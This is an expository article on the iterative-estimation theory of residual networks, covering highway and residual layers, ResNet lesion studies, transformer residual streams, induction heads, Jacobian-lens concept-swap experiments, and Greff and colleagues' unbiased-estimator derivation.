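# Iterative estimation as an account of what residual layers compute

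## Residual connections and the puzzle they pose

Iterative estimation is a theory of what the layers of a residual network compute. In a residual network, each layer or small group of layers adds a correction to a running vector, whereas layers in an older kind of network replace the vector. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that these corrections refine one shared estimate rather than build a new description of the input at every step. They had image recognition in mind. Today's large language models are also residual networks, but whether the theory holds for them is still disputed.

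A *layer* is one step of a neural network's computation. It turns one list of numbers into another using a rule whose parameters are adjusted during training. The list passed from one layer to the next is a *hidden state*, and each entry in it is a *unit*. A *feature* is a property of the input that a unit, or a direction in the space of hidden states, tracks, such as an edge at a certain angle in a photograph or the fact that a sentence is in French. The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is on an example. The *gradient* of the loss with respect to some quantity is the direction in which a small change to that quantity raises the loss fastest. Training computes the gradient with respect to the parameters and moves them slightly in the opposite direction, many thousands of times. One can also compute the gradient with respect to a hidden state, which shows how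 that state would have to change to improve the output.

### Three kinds of layer

A plain layer computes

y = H(x)

where x is the incoming hidden state and H is usually a matrix multiplication followed by a simple nonlinear function. After this step x is gone. Whatever later layers need from it has to survive inside y.

In *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015), Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber introduced a layer that can also copy. Their highway layer is

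y = H(x)T(x) + x(1 - T(x))

with all multiplications done unit by unit. T(x), the transform gate, holds a number between 0 and 1 for each unit. Near 0 the unit keeps its old value, and near 1 it takes the new value that H proposes. The layer computes the gate from x itself, so the mixture of copying and transforming can differ from one input to the next. Srivastava and colleagues started training with the gates mostly closed, so that an untrained network passes its input along almost unaltered.

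The residual layer drops the gate:

y = x + F(x)

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) built networks of this form, which they called ResNets, in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. F is typically two or three layers deep. These layers and the skip connection, which carries x around them, make up a residual block. The vector F(x) is the block's update.

The highway layer is a residual layer in disguise, as Greff and colleagues pointed out. Set F(x) = T(x)(H(x) - x) and substitute:

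x + T(x)(H(x) - x) = x + H(x)T(x) - xT(x) = H(x)T(x) + x(1 - T(x))

The update of a highway layer is the difference between the proposed value and the current one, scaled by the gate. When the gate is fully open, T(x) = 1, the update is H(x) - x and the output is H(x), the same as in a plain layer. A residual block can therefore discard its input if training gives it an update that contains -x. The addition in the formula makes refinement easy to express but does not force a block to refine its input, so only measurements on trained networks can show what the blocks do.

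### Why anyone added skip connections

The motive was practical, because very deep plain networks trained badly. Srivastava and colleagues trained plain and highway networks of 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers to recognise handwritten digits. They gave both kinds about 5,000 parameters per layer and tried 100 random training settings for each. Plain networks with 10 or 20 layers did very well, but deeper ones got steadily worse. At 100 layers, the highway network performed more than a hundred times better than a plain network of similar size.

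He and colleagues saw the same thing on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their plain 34-layer network misclassified 28.54% of validation images, against 27.94% for a plain 18-layer one. The difference is small, but the deeper network also had a higher error on its training images, so overfitting cannot explain it. Copying the 18 trained layers into the larger network and having the extra layers pass their input through unchanged would have matched the shallow network, but training found no solution that good. In the residual form, a layer can pass its input through unchanged if training pushes F to zero. Adding skip connections, which required no extra parameters, reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.03%, while the 18-layer network's error barely changed (27.88%).

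Researchers disagree about why plain networks fail in this way. The usual explanation is vanishing gradients: the gradient shrinks as it passes back through many layers, until the early ones receive almost no signal. He and colleagues doubted that this explained their results. Their plain networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs to a standard range, and the gradients they measured had not vanished. They guessed that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly, but did not identify the cause. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) instead bases its account of residual networks on vanishing gradients. Explaining why skip connections help training would still leave open what the layers compute once training is over.

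### Stages in image networks

F(x) and x must have the same shape to be added, but image networks change the shape of the hidden state with depth. Early layers hold a few maps of the image at fine resolution, each recording where one filter responds, and later layers hold many maps at coarse resolution. A ResNet is therefore divided into *stages*, runs of residual blocks within which the shape stays fixed. Between stages, the skip connection has to pad x with zeros or multiply it by a learned matrix instead of copying it unchanged.

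*Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) describes a 110-layer ResNet that recurs in this literature. The network's 54 blocks form three stages of 18. The first stage works on 16 feature maps of 32 by 32 positions, the second on 32 maps of 16 by 16, and the third on 64 maps of 8 by 8, so the hidden state shrinks from 16,384 numbers in the first stage to 4,096 in the last. The ResNets for ImageNet have four stages of unequal length, with 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks in the 50-layer version and 3, 8, 36 and 3 in the 152-layer version.

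Stages matter for the theory because they limit which units we can compare. Within a stage, unit 200 before a block and unit 200 after it have the same position in the vector, so it makes sense to ask whether they represent the same feature. The question has no obvious meaning for units in different stages.

### The transformer's residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has no such borders, so in the terms used for image networks it is one long stage. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector called an embedding, and keeps one running vector of fixed width at each token position from the first layer to the last. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the *residual stream*.

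Each transformer layer makes two updates. An attention sublayer brings in information from other token positions, and then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, works on each position separately. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write layer l as

a = Attention(Norm(h_l))
ĥ = h_l + a
m = MLP(Norm(ĥ))
h_(l+1) = ĥ + m

Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. In its classic form, layer normalisation, it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability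 the model gave the actual next token.

The position of Norm affects training. In the arrangement above, called *pre-normalisation*, each sublayer normalises its own copy of the stream, and only the additions change the stream itself. The original transformer normalised after each addition, giving Norm(h + F(h)). Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, showed that this older arrangement produces large gradients near the output at the start of training, which is why it needs a warm-up period of very small steps. On a German-to-English translation task, a model of the older type scored 8.45 without warm-up and about 34 with it on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Pre-normalised models reached comparable results without warm-up. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes pre-normalisation as the current standard.

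With pre-normalisation, the stream at any depth is exactly the embedding plus the sum of all the updates so far. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from it through one matrix and writes to it through another, and what the layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. They also note that rotating the whole stream and adjusting the matrices to match would not change the model's behaviour. Individual units of the stream are therefore no more special than other directions in it, and for transformers it is safer to think of features as directions.

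Csordás and colleagues explain that the stream, as a running sum, tends to grow as updates accumulate, while every sublayer's output has the same expected size at the start of training. A late update therefore changes the stream's direction less than an early one. Training can compensate with larger weights, but the usual penalty on large weights discourages this. So if late layers change the stream only slightly, they may be refining an estimate, or they may just be adding to a vector that has already grown large.

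Because the stream has the same width at every layer, one can apply the output step early. The *logit lens* applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the stream after an intermediate layer and treats the result as a prediction of the next token. This is a form of what *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls early exiting. Applying the lens at every layer gives a sequence of provisional predictions that one can compare with the final one.

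Some transformers no longer use a single residual stream. *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still describes pre-normalised transformers as the predominant design, but it lists Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the leading models with altered residual connections. DeepSeek-V4 has several parallel streams, and learned matrices mix them from layer to layer under constraints that keep the signal stable (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most tools for inspecting transformers assume one stream and do not carry over directly to multi-stream models. Findings from single-stream models may not extend to these newer designs either.

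### The puzzle

Removing one layer from a trained plain network gives the next layer inputs unlike any it received in training, and the error spreads through every later layer. In a residual network, one can delete F but keep the skip connection, so that x passes through unchanged. Researchers call this a lesion. Veit and colleagues found that removing any one layer left a 15-layer plain network performing at chance, while removing almost any single block from a 110-layer ResNet did no noticeable harm. This is very odd if each layer builds its features from those the previous layer made.

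Arithmetic explains part of the puzzle. If F(x) is small compared with x, removing the block barely changes the next block's input. He et al. found that residual blocks respond more weakly than plain layers, and more weakly still in deeper networks. Yet depth helps. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, their ResNets' error fell from 8.75% with 20 layers to an average of 6.61% with 110. It is hard to see why the added blocks help as a group when a network that deep can usually lose any one of them with little harm.

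Lesions are not always harmless. Srivastava and colleagues closed the gates of one layer at a time in 50-layer highway networks. In the network trained on handwritten digits, closing any one of layers 15 to 45 made almost no difference. In the network trained on CIFAR-100, a harder set of images in 100 categories, closing any one of roughly the first 40 layers noticeably hurt performance. Greff and colleagues later summarized the highway lesions as causing only a minor drop, which describes the digit network better than the CIFAR-100 network. Networks seem to tolerate the loss of a layer less well when their task is more demanding.

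Language models raise the same difficulty. Some studies find that transformers still work when their middle layers are skipped or swapped, while others trace mechanisms that run through several layers in sequence. Csordás and colleagues begin from this tension.

Researchers have proposed four competing explanations for this. The traditional *representation view* holds that each layer builds new features from those of earlier layers. The *iterative estimation view* of Greff and colleagues holds that the blocks of a stage produce successively better estimates of the same features. They also derive the highway and residual formulas from this view. The *iterative inference view* of Jastrzębski and colleagues holds that each block moves the hidden state in a direction that lowers the loss. The *ensemble view* of Veit and colleagues holds that a residual network acts as a collection of many paths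 from input to output, most of them short, that depend little on one another.

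## The representation view: each layer builds new features

On the representation view, features become more abstract from one layer to the next. This is the oldest of the four views, and Greff and colleagues call it a pervasive assumption in work on deep learning.

### Edges, parts, objects

Greff and colleagues trace the representation view to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who in 1962 described how single cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to patterns of light. Cells they called simple fired for a bar or edge at one angle in one place, while complex cells fired for that angle over a range of places. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell gets its input from many simple cells tuned to the same angle, and so combines features tied to single places into a more general one.

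Convolutional networks, long the standard design for image recognition, have a similar layout. The first layer slides small filters over the image, and each later layer slides its own filters over the maps from the layer below. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised what the units of such a network had learned. For a given unit, they collected the image patches that activated it most and traced the response back to the pixels that caused it. Units in the second layer responded to corners and other places where edges meet, and units in the third to textures such as mesh. Some units in the fourth layer responded to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and some in the fifth to whole objects in many poses. This network had no skip connections, so the result may not apply to residual networks.

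The hierarchy also gives a reason why depth should help. Suppose that eyes, noses and mouths each come in five shapes. A network that matched whole faces to stored templates in one step would need 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 templates. A network that first detects parts needs 15 part detectors and one more unit to combine them, and it can reuse the eye detectors for cats. Kaiming He and colleagues thought of their residual networks this way. They attributed a 28% relative improvement on COCO, an object-detection benchmark, solely to their "extremely deep representations".

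Even with a skip connection, a residual block can build a new feature by writing it into a direction that earlier blocks left free. Most of the vector would then pass through unchanged, as it does in trained residual networks. A small update is therefore weak evidence against the representation view, especially in a transformer, whose residual stream has thousands of spare dimensions.

### Induction heads: a mechanism that needs two layers

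The clearest example of one layer building on another comes from very small transformers. An attention sublayer contains several *heads* that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query from the stream and compares it with the keys computed at that position and all earlier ones. The head then copies information into the current position from the positions whose keys match the query well.

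Elhage and colleagues found what they named *induction heads* in models with two attention layers and no MLPs. An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early on and "Ada" comes up again, the head raises the score of "Lovelace". (Assume for simplicity that each name is one token.)

The work starts in the first layer, where a different head attends from every position to the one just before it and writes a transformed copy of that earlier token into the stream. Write e(t) for the embedding of token t and P for the matrix that does the copying. Leaving out normalisation and all other updates, the stream at the position of "Lovelace" is now

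h = e(Lovelace) + P e(Ada)

In the second layer, the induction head at the later "Ada" compares its query with the key at this position. If M stands for the product of the head's query and key matrices, the match score is

e(Ada)ᵀ M h = e(Ada)ᵀ M e(Lovelace) + e(Ada)ᵀ M P e(Ada)

Training makes the last term large whenever both ends of it have the same token, which happens exactly when the token before the position being compared matches the current token. The head therefore attends to "Lovelace" and copies it into the prediction.

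Without the first head, the last term disappears. The remaining term compares only "Ada" with "Lovelace", which don't by themselves indicate that one followed the other earlier in the text. A one-layer model can learn from its training data that "Lovelace" often follows "Ada", but it cannot learn a pairing that first appears in the current text. Elhage and colleagues tested induction heads on repeated random sequences of tokens and showed that they can.

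The first head writes a new fact, "the previous token was Ada", for a later layer to use. This is hard to describe as a refinement, because it neither improves the estimate of the token at that position, which the model already has, nor brings the prediction there closer to the right answer. Induction heads therefore show that transformers can compose features across layers. Two-layer models cannot show how much of a large model's depth goes into such composition.

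### Two-hop questions and the Jacobian lens

Larger models can be tested on prompts that require an unstated intermediate concept, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. If the layers build on each other, a representation of "spider" should appear in the middle layers before a representation of "8" does, and replacing the spider representation with one for an animal that has a different number of legs should change the answer.

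Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran this test on models of the Claude family, made by their employer Anthropic. They needed a way to read the stream in the middle of the network, and built one from derivatives. If one nudges the stream at layer ℓ and position t, the stream at the final layer shifts too, both at t and at every later position t'. The Jacobian is the matrix that gives the size of each such shift per unit of nudge. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

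J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_(final, t') / ∂h_(ℓ, t) ], with t' ≥ t

The *Jacobian lens* then treats this one matrix as a stand-in for all the layers above ℓ:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U Norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the model's output matrix. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction in the stream for one vocabulary token. Pushing the stream along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average over many contexts, to produce "spider" now or later. The Jacobian is averaged because one from a single prompt would mix this general tendency with how the model uses the concept in that prompt. Unlike a tuned lens, this lens is not trained to match the model's output. In the experiments of Gurnee and colleagues, the tuned lens tended to skip the intermediate step and show the answer.

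In roughly the first third of the network, the lens returns mostly noise. From about 38% to 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5, it returns concepts that often neither repeat the input nor predict the next token. In one example, the model had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top entries went from "arithmetic" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later ones. The lens switched to "edly", the token the model produced next, only in the last few layers. Gurnee and colleagues call the middle band a workspace, after a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once.

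They also looked for the start of this band without using the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a blend of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the stream at that position followed the blend smoothly. From about 38% of the depth onwards, it lay close to one country or the other, switching abruptly at some threshold. Layers that refine an estimate could also settle on one country this way, so the experiment does not favour the representation view. It does suggest that the boundary is a property of the model and not just an artefact of the lens. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the layers before it hold no such concepts or whether the lens does not detect them.

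### Swapping the intermediate answer

A concept can be present in the stream without doing anything there. To find out whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another. They took the lens directions for, say, "spider" and "ant" as the two columns of a matrix V, computed the coordinates c of the stream along them, and swapped the two coordinates:

h_new = h + V(swap(c) - c)

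The swap left everything in the stream outside those two directions unchanged, but it changed the model's top answer to the question about legs from 8 to 6. A test over 50 two-hop prompts used replacements chosen at random from the same category. The answer that fit the replacement became the top prediction in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both of the larger models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

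A less interesting possible explanation for this result is that the direction for "ant" contains a little of the direction for "6", so the swap simply inserts the new answer. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Anthropic asked for a public review, considers a related possibility in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might add a general "Frenchness" component to a separate "capital city" component and arrive at Paris. The two components could then come from different layers, with neither depending on the other.

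Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the intermediate or the answer at different depths. If the intermediate worked only through a hidden trace of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth, but the intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier. Nanda finds this persuasive. However, in a replication on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts, so the additive shortcut may be real for some questions.

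Another check used a representation of the intermediate built without the lens. To represent "China", for example, the researchers averaged the stream over prompts that imply China through different clues and subtracted the average over all intermediates. They then split the resulting vector into a part that a few lens directions can express and a remainder. The lens part accounted for 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values. So most of what the later layers act on lies in the lens directions.

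Opus 4.5 showed a longer chain when computing (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The intermediate result 21 reached the top of the lens ranking at about 71% of the depth, 42 followed about 8% later, and the answer 49 reached the top only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues report that patching experiments, in which they replaced activations at particular depths, gave the same order. Nanda points out that they sampled only some layers, so the steps may be less sharply separated than they look.

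The same swap also worked for different questions about one concept. With "China" in place of "France", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the prompt. Across 16 functions of this kind, applied to countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps put the intended answer on top at normal strength, and 101 did at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. Although most swaps failed at normal strength, the results roughly fit the representation view, in which one layer computes a good feature and many later computations use it, just as one eye detector serves several kinds of face.

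### Replications and failures

Nanda reports replicating the core claims on Qwen3.6-27B and accepts that models keep intermediate variables in some shared space that the lens approximates, but is less sure of the finer claims about that space's structure. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) rebuilt eleven families of experiments and ran them on the same open model, with mixed results.

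| Experiment | Gurnee and colleagues (Claude) | Wang and Reid (Qwen3.6-27B) |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the intermediate in a two-hop question | 54–70% | 52% |
| Swap one concept across many functions | 40% | 42% |
| Swap the item the model is about to name; new item reaches the top 5 | 59–88% | 69% |
| Inject an unrelated concept and ask the model to report it | reported in most trials | no concept above rank 173 |

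The swaps that bear on composition held up well, especially given that Qwen answered only 63% of the two-hop questions correctly to begin with. The experiment on reporting an injected concept failed altogether, as did one in which the researchers named a category and looked for signs that the model had thought of a member of it. Wang and Reid also found that Qwen held 0.7 words of a list in the workspace, against about 25 in the original. This comparison is shaky because Gurnee and colleagues give 25 as the number of lens directions active at once, and found only about six words present when the words in a list were unrelated. Wang and Reid attribute the low count to what their lens could read out, since a different way of counting raised it to 2.0.

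Other open models also respond to the lens directions. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), adding a word's direction halfway through the network made that word the top prediction for at least 92% of words in 18 of 19 models. This is an easier test than redirecting a chain of reasoning, because the lens defines each direction by its effect on the output. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) reports concept swaps in five models, including swaps of concepts whose names take several tokens. The swaps promoted the intended answer in 27.6% to 60.9% of trials.

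Whether a swap works can depend heavily on the layer where it is made. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a prompt that asks Gemma-3-4B for the opposite of "undue". Swapping "undue" for "rural" produced "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. After layer 21 or 22, no such swap worked because later positions had already received the relevant information from the word. For another pair, "comfortable" and "unfold", the swap failed at every layer, since the lens did not rank "comfortable" among its top five until layer 23. The narrow window fits the idea that particular layers do particular jobs in a fixed order. It also means that a swap may fail because the lens detects the concept too late, even if the intermediate step exists.

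### One level of features may take many layers

All this evidence concerns a small part of what the stream carries. In Gurnee and colleagues' measurements, lens directions never explained more than 10% of its variance. When they removed the ten strongest directions at each position over a wide band of layers, two-hop accuracy fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification hardly moved. Ordinary next-token prediction also suffered much less than two-hop reasoning. In a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer when asked which language the passage was in, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. What most layers do for most tokens therefore does not depend on a chain of concepts that the lens can decode into vocabulary tokens, though it may still depend on features that no token describes.

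The lens is also not neutral between the competing views. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) derives it as an expectation over the model's anticipated outputs. "Spider" in the middle layers does not predict the next token, but one could still call it a forecast of something the model might write later. The swaps are evidence that it is more than a forecast, since later layers use it as the input to a further step.

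A new concept can appear even when the layer that produces it shares its weights with an earlier layer. Wang and Reid also studied Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs the same 48 layers four times. When the model was given a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the lens showed only words like "boots" and "footwear" during the first pass, and "Italy" appeared in the second. This can accurately be described either as building a new feature from an old one or as another round of an iterative procedure.

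Greff and colleagues allow for such cases by quoting a concession from the 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues, who write that the chain of computations behind each concept "may be much deeper than the graph of the concepts themselves". A network could have five levels of concepts and use ten layers for each. Greff and colleagues accept that, read this way, the representation view is compatible with the finding that residual networks can lose almost any single layer. Only the stricter claim, that every layer forms a new level, conflicts with the finding.

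The remaining dispute is about what the layers between one level and the next do. In the arithmetic problem that Opus 4.5 solved, several layers probably separate the point where 21 ranks first from the point where 42 does. Each of these layers might supply a partial result that the next one needs, in which case removing or reordering them should ruin the answer. Or they might refine an estimate of 42 that is already roughly in place, in which case removing one should only make the estimate somewhat less precise. Nanda notes that the lens shows which variables a model stores but reveals little about how the model computes them, so it is hard to distinguish these possibilities with the lens. The second possibility does fit one detail of the experiment, which is that 21, 42 and 49 all rose in the ranking together early in the workspace, before they separated in the order of the calculation.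 The model may have had a rough estimate of the answer before it finished the first step, or the lens may have ranked all numbers higher once the prompt called for arithmetic.

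## The iterative estimation view: layers re-estimate the same features

According to Greff and colleagues, the first block of a stage computes a rough version of the stage's final features, and the other blocks refine it. If the first block detects simple shapes, the later ones detect the same shapes more accurately. The level of abstraction changes where the network changes the dimension of its hidden state, so levels correspond to stages rather than layers.

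Greff and colleagues call this *unrolled* iterative estimation. An iterative method starts from a guess and applies the same correction repeatedly, and unrolling it means writing each round as a separate layer. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) gives LISTA as an example of a network designed this way. LISTA learns the steps of an older algorithm for finding solutions with few non-zero entries, so its designer knows what every layer is estimating. The same paper warns that an arbitrary stack of residual blocks need not follow any single coherent process. Nobody specifies the intermediate features of a ResNet that learns to classify photographs, so Greff and colleagues had to define the target of the estimate in some other way.

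### Feature identity and the residual layer

A skip connection pairs each unit before a block with the unit in the same position after it. *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020) points out that one therefore cannot reorder the units on only one side of the block, whereas in a plain network one can reorder a layer's units by adjusting the weights to match. This pairing does not establish whether the two units represent the same feature.

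Greff and colleagues answer it with a condition from statistics. Let a_k be the value of one unit after block k, and let A be the unknown value towards which that unit's feature is converging. Both depend on the input image. The unit preserves *feature identity* if, for every block in the stage,

E[a_k - A] = 0

where E is the average over all images. In other words, a_k is an unbiased estimator of A. It may be far off on any one image as long as the errors cancel out overall.

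The residual layer follows in two lines. Subtract the condition for block k-1 from the condition for block k, and A drops out:

E[a_k - A] - E[a_(k-1) - A] = E[a_k - a_(k-1)] = 0

Now call the difference between the two values F:

a_k = a_(k-1) + F, with E[F] = 0

This is a residual layer whose update averages zero.

The substantive claim in this derivation is that the update has zero mean. The additive form adds nothing, because any layer can be written as its input plus a difference. Later authors often treat addition itself as refinement. *Rethinking the shape convention of an MLP* (2025), for example, describes every attention and feed-forward sublayer of a transformer as contributing "additive refinements". A zero-mean update also leaves any existing bias unchanged. If the first block's values are too high by 3 on average, every later block's values will also be too high by 3 on average.

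Greff and colleagues consider the zero mean a reasonable assumption, especially in networks with batch normalisation. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of each channel (the map that one filter produces), but it then adds a learned shift, so training can give the update any mean. The ResNets that Greff and colleagues had in mind, those of He and colleagues, also apply a nonlinear function called a ReLU after the addition, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This can only raise the average, so the values would tend to drift upwards even with zero-mean updates.

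*Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) includes an experiment that violated the zero-mean condition, although it was designed for another purpose. It moved the ReLU to the end of F, which prevented any update from being negative. Such an update averages zero only if it is always zero, so every block that did anything violated the condition. The error on CIFAR-10 rose from 6.61% to 7.84% with 110 layers and from 5.93% to 6.14% with 164. Zero-mean updates may be useful, but a residual network can evidently do quite well without them.

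Greff and colleagues argue separately that blocks stay close to their input. A residual block can easily copy its input x, but to replace it the block has to learn to produce -x, which should be at least as hard as copying is for a plain layer. Since the residual form helps in practice, they infer that replacement is rare. They also cite Srivastava and colleagues, who found that most transform gates in highway networks were nearly closed for any one image, though different gates opened for different images. Most units therefore copied their old value most of the time.

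### The highway layer as a weighted average

To derive the highway layer, suppose that a block has the old estimate a and also a fresh estimate H of the same feature. Both are unbiased. The variance of the old estimate's error is σ1², that of the new one's is σ2², and the covariance of the two errors is σ12. The block mixes them:

q = (1 - T)a + TH

The weights have to add up to one, since otherwise q would be wrong on average whenever A has a non-zero mean. The variance of the error in q is

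(1 - T)²σ1² + 2T(1 - T)σ12 + T²σ2²

Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives the best mixture:

T = α1 / (α1 + α2), with α1 = σ1² - σ12 and α2 = σ2² - σ12

If one network computes H from the previous hidden state and another computes the transform gate T, the result is a highway layer.

If an old estimate has error variance 4, a new one has error variance 1, and their errors are independent (σ12 = 0), then T = 4/5 = 0.8. The mixture has variance 0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × 1 = 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8, which is lower than that of either estimate, so even a poor old estimate is worth keeping at a small weight.

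A highway network computes T by applying the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(-z)) to the gate's pre-activation z. For the best mixture, z must equal log(α1/α2), which is log 4 ≈ 1.39 in the example. Greff and colleagues print this ratio inverted because they dropped a minus sign from the logistic function. Using their ratio would set the gate to 0.2, giving most of the weight to the worse estimate and raising the variance to 2.6.

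The formula gives a meaning to the gate's initial bias, which people had chosen by trial and error. At the start of training, z is roughly equal to this bias. If the errors are independent, a bias of -1 amounts to assuming that a new estimate has about 2.7 times the error variance of the old one. A bias of -6, the best value that He and colleagues found for their gated networks, corresponds to a ratio of about 400.

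Independence is a strong assumption because the block computes H from the old hidden state, so H may contain some of the same errors. If the variances stay at 4 and 1 but the covariance is 1.5, then α1 = 2.5 and α2 = -0.5, and the best T is 1.25. A gate cannot exceed 1, so the best available choice is T = 1, which makes the block a plain layer. The derivation therefore gives a highway layer that keeps part of its old value only if the errors are not too strongly correlated.

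Weights that add up to one keep the mixture unbiased when the gate is fixed, but not always when it varies with the image, as a real gate does. If the gate opens mostly on images where H is too high, the mixture will be too high on average even though H is not.

### The test on a 50-layer ResNet

Greff and colleagues tested the condition on the 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They ran 5,000 validation images through it, recorded the output of every block, and computed the mean and standard deviation of the estimation error a_k - A for each unit, then averaged both over the units. In the first three stages the mean error stayed close to zero, and in every stage the standard deviation fell from block to block. The fourth stage was biased because its earlier outputs were too low. They called this a probable weak link in the architecture.

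They never state what they used for A, which by their own definition is unknown. The natural substitute is the output of the stage's last block. With that choice, the error after block k is just the sum of the updates still to come, with the sign reversed:

a_k - A = -(F_(k+1) + ... + F_L)

where L is the number of blocks in the stage. The spread of this error has to reach zero at the last block, and it will usually shrink on the way there because fewer updates remain.

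A unit that starts at zero and takes four independent random steps, each with mean 0 and variance 1, would pass the test even though its steps do not estimate anything. Its mean error relative to its final value is zero throughout. After the first step, three steps remain, so the standard deviation of the error is √3 ≈ 1.73. It then falls to 1.41, 1 and 0 over the next three steps.

Hidden states that move in an orderly way can also pass the test for iterative estimation. *Residual Alignment* (2024) found that in ResNets that generalise well, the successive hidden states for one image are equally spaced along a straight line. If the movements along these lines average to zero across images, the mean error is zero and the spread of the errors falls by the same amount at every block. This would be true whether each line led from a rough estimate to a better one or from one feature to another.

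The near-zero mean in three of the stages is more informative, because choosing the last output as A does not guarantee it. But it still leaves room for new features. Suppose a unit has the value +1 for images that contain a curve and -1 for the rest, and that half of the images contain one. A block subtracts this value and writes +1 for images with a dog and -1 for those without, again half and half. The average update is zero, yet the unit has stopped detecting curves and now detects dogs. In the other direction, a block that doubles a unit with a positive mean violates the condition without changing what the unit detects. The bias in the fourth stage may be no more than growth of this kind. (Transformers have biases in their intermediate states too, which is what the tuned lens corrects for.)

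Averaging over units weakens the test further. The condition applies to each unit separately, but in an average, units that are too high can offset others that are too low.

### What would show that the feature stays the same

A stronger condition would have to hold for each value of the target, not just on average over all images. Among images for which a unit ends the stage at 5, its earlier values should average 5, and among those for which it ends at 2, they should average 2. Regressing the unit's value after each block on its final value would test this, and the slope should be 1 at every block. For the random walk, the slopes are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. For the unit that switched from curves to dogs, the slope before the switch is 0 if curves and dogs occur independently. A slope of 0.7 would be hard to interpret, since an estimator may keep its early estimates near the average when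 the evidence is weak, but a slope near 0 would mean that the early value did not estimate the later one. Greff and colleagues do not report these slopes.

Greff and colleagues reproduce pictures of what one channel responds to from *Visualizing Residual Networks* (Chu, Yang and Tadinada, 2017). For several channels in a 50-layer ResNet, this student project collected the nine image patches that most activated each channel after each block of a stage. In the reproduced example, three of the nine patches after the first block show light sources and six show bright reflections. After later blocks, eight of the nine show reflections. This looks like refinement, but the channel was "not randomly chosen", according to the original caption.

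The eight channels that Chu and colleagues picked at random are more varied. One barely changed over its stage. Another responded mostly to men in suits after the first block and only to men in suits by the end. A third responded first to slightly curved lines and later to loops and tighter curves. Channel 210 had no recognisable preference after the first block but later responded to parallel lines, a change that is hard to describe as improving an earlier estimate. For comparison, Chu and colleagues looked at AlexNet, an older network without skip connections, and found few pairs of channels in neighbouring layers that shared more than one top image.

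Their most instructive case is another hand-picked channel, for tandem bicycles. One of its top nine images showed a tandem after the first block of the last stage, six did after the next block, and all nine did at the end. The updates responded to other features, one to bicycles with two seats and the other to spokes. So the blocks detected new features and used them to refine an existing detector.

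Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, put a number on this for nearly every block of a smaller network. For each channel, Longon generated one image that maximally activates the channel at the block's input and another that maximally activates the block's update. The *mix ratio* compares how strongly the channel responds to each of them at the block's output:

M = output for the input's favourite image / output for the update's favourite image

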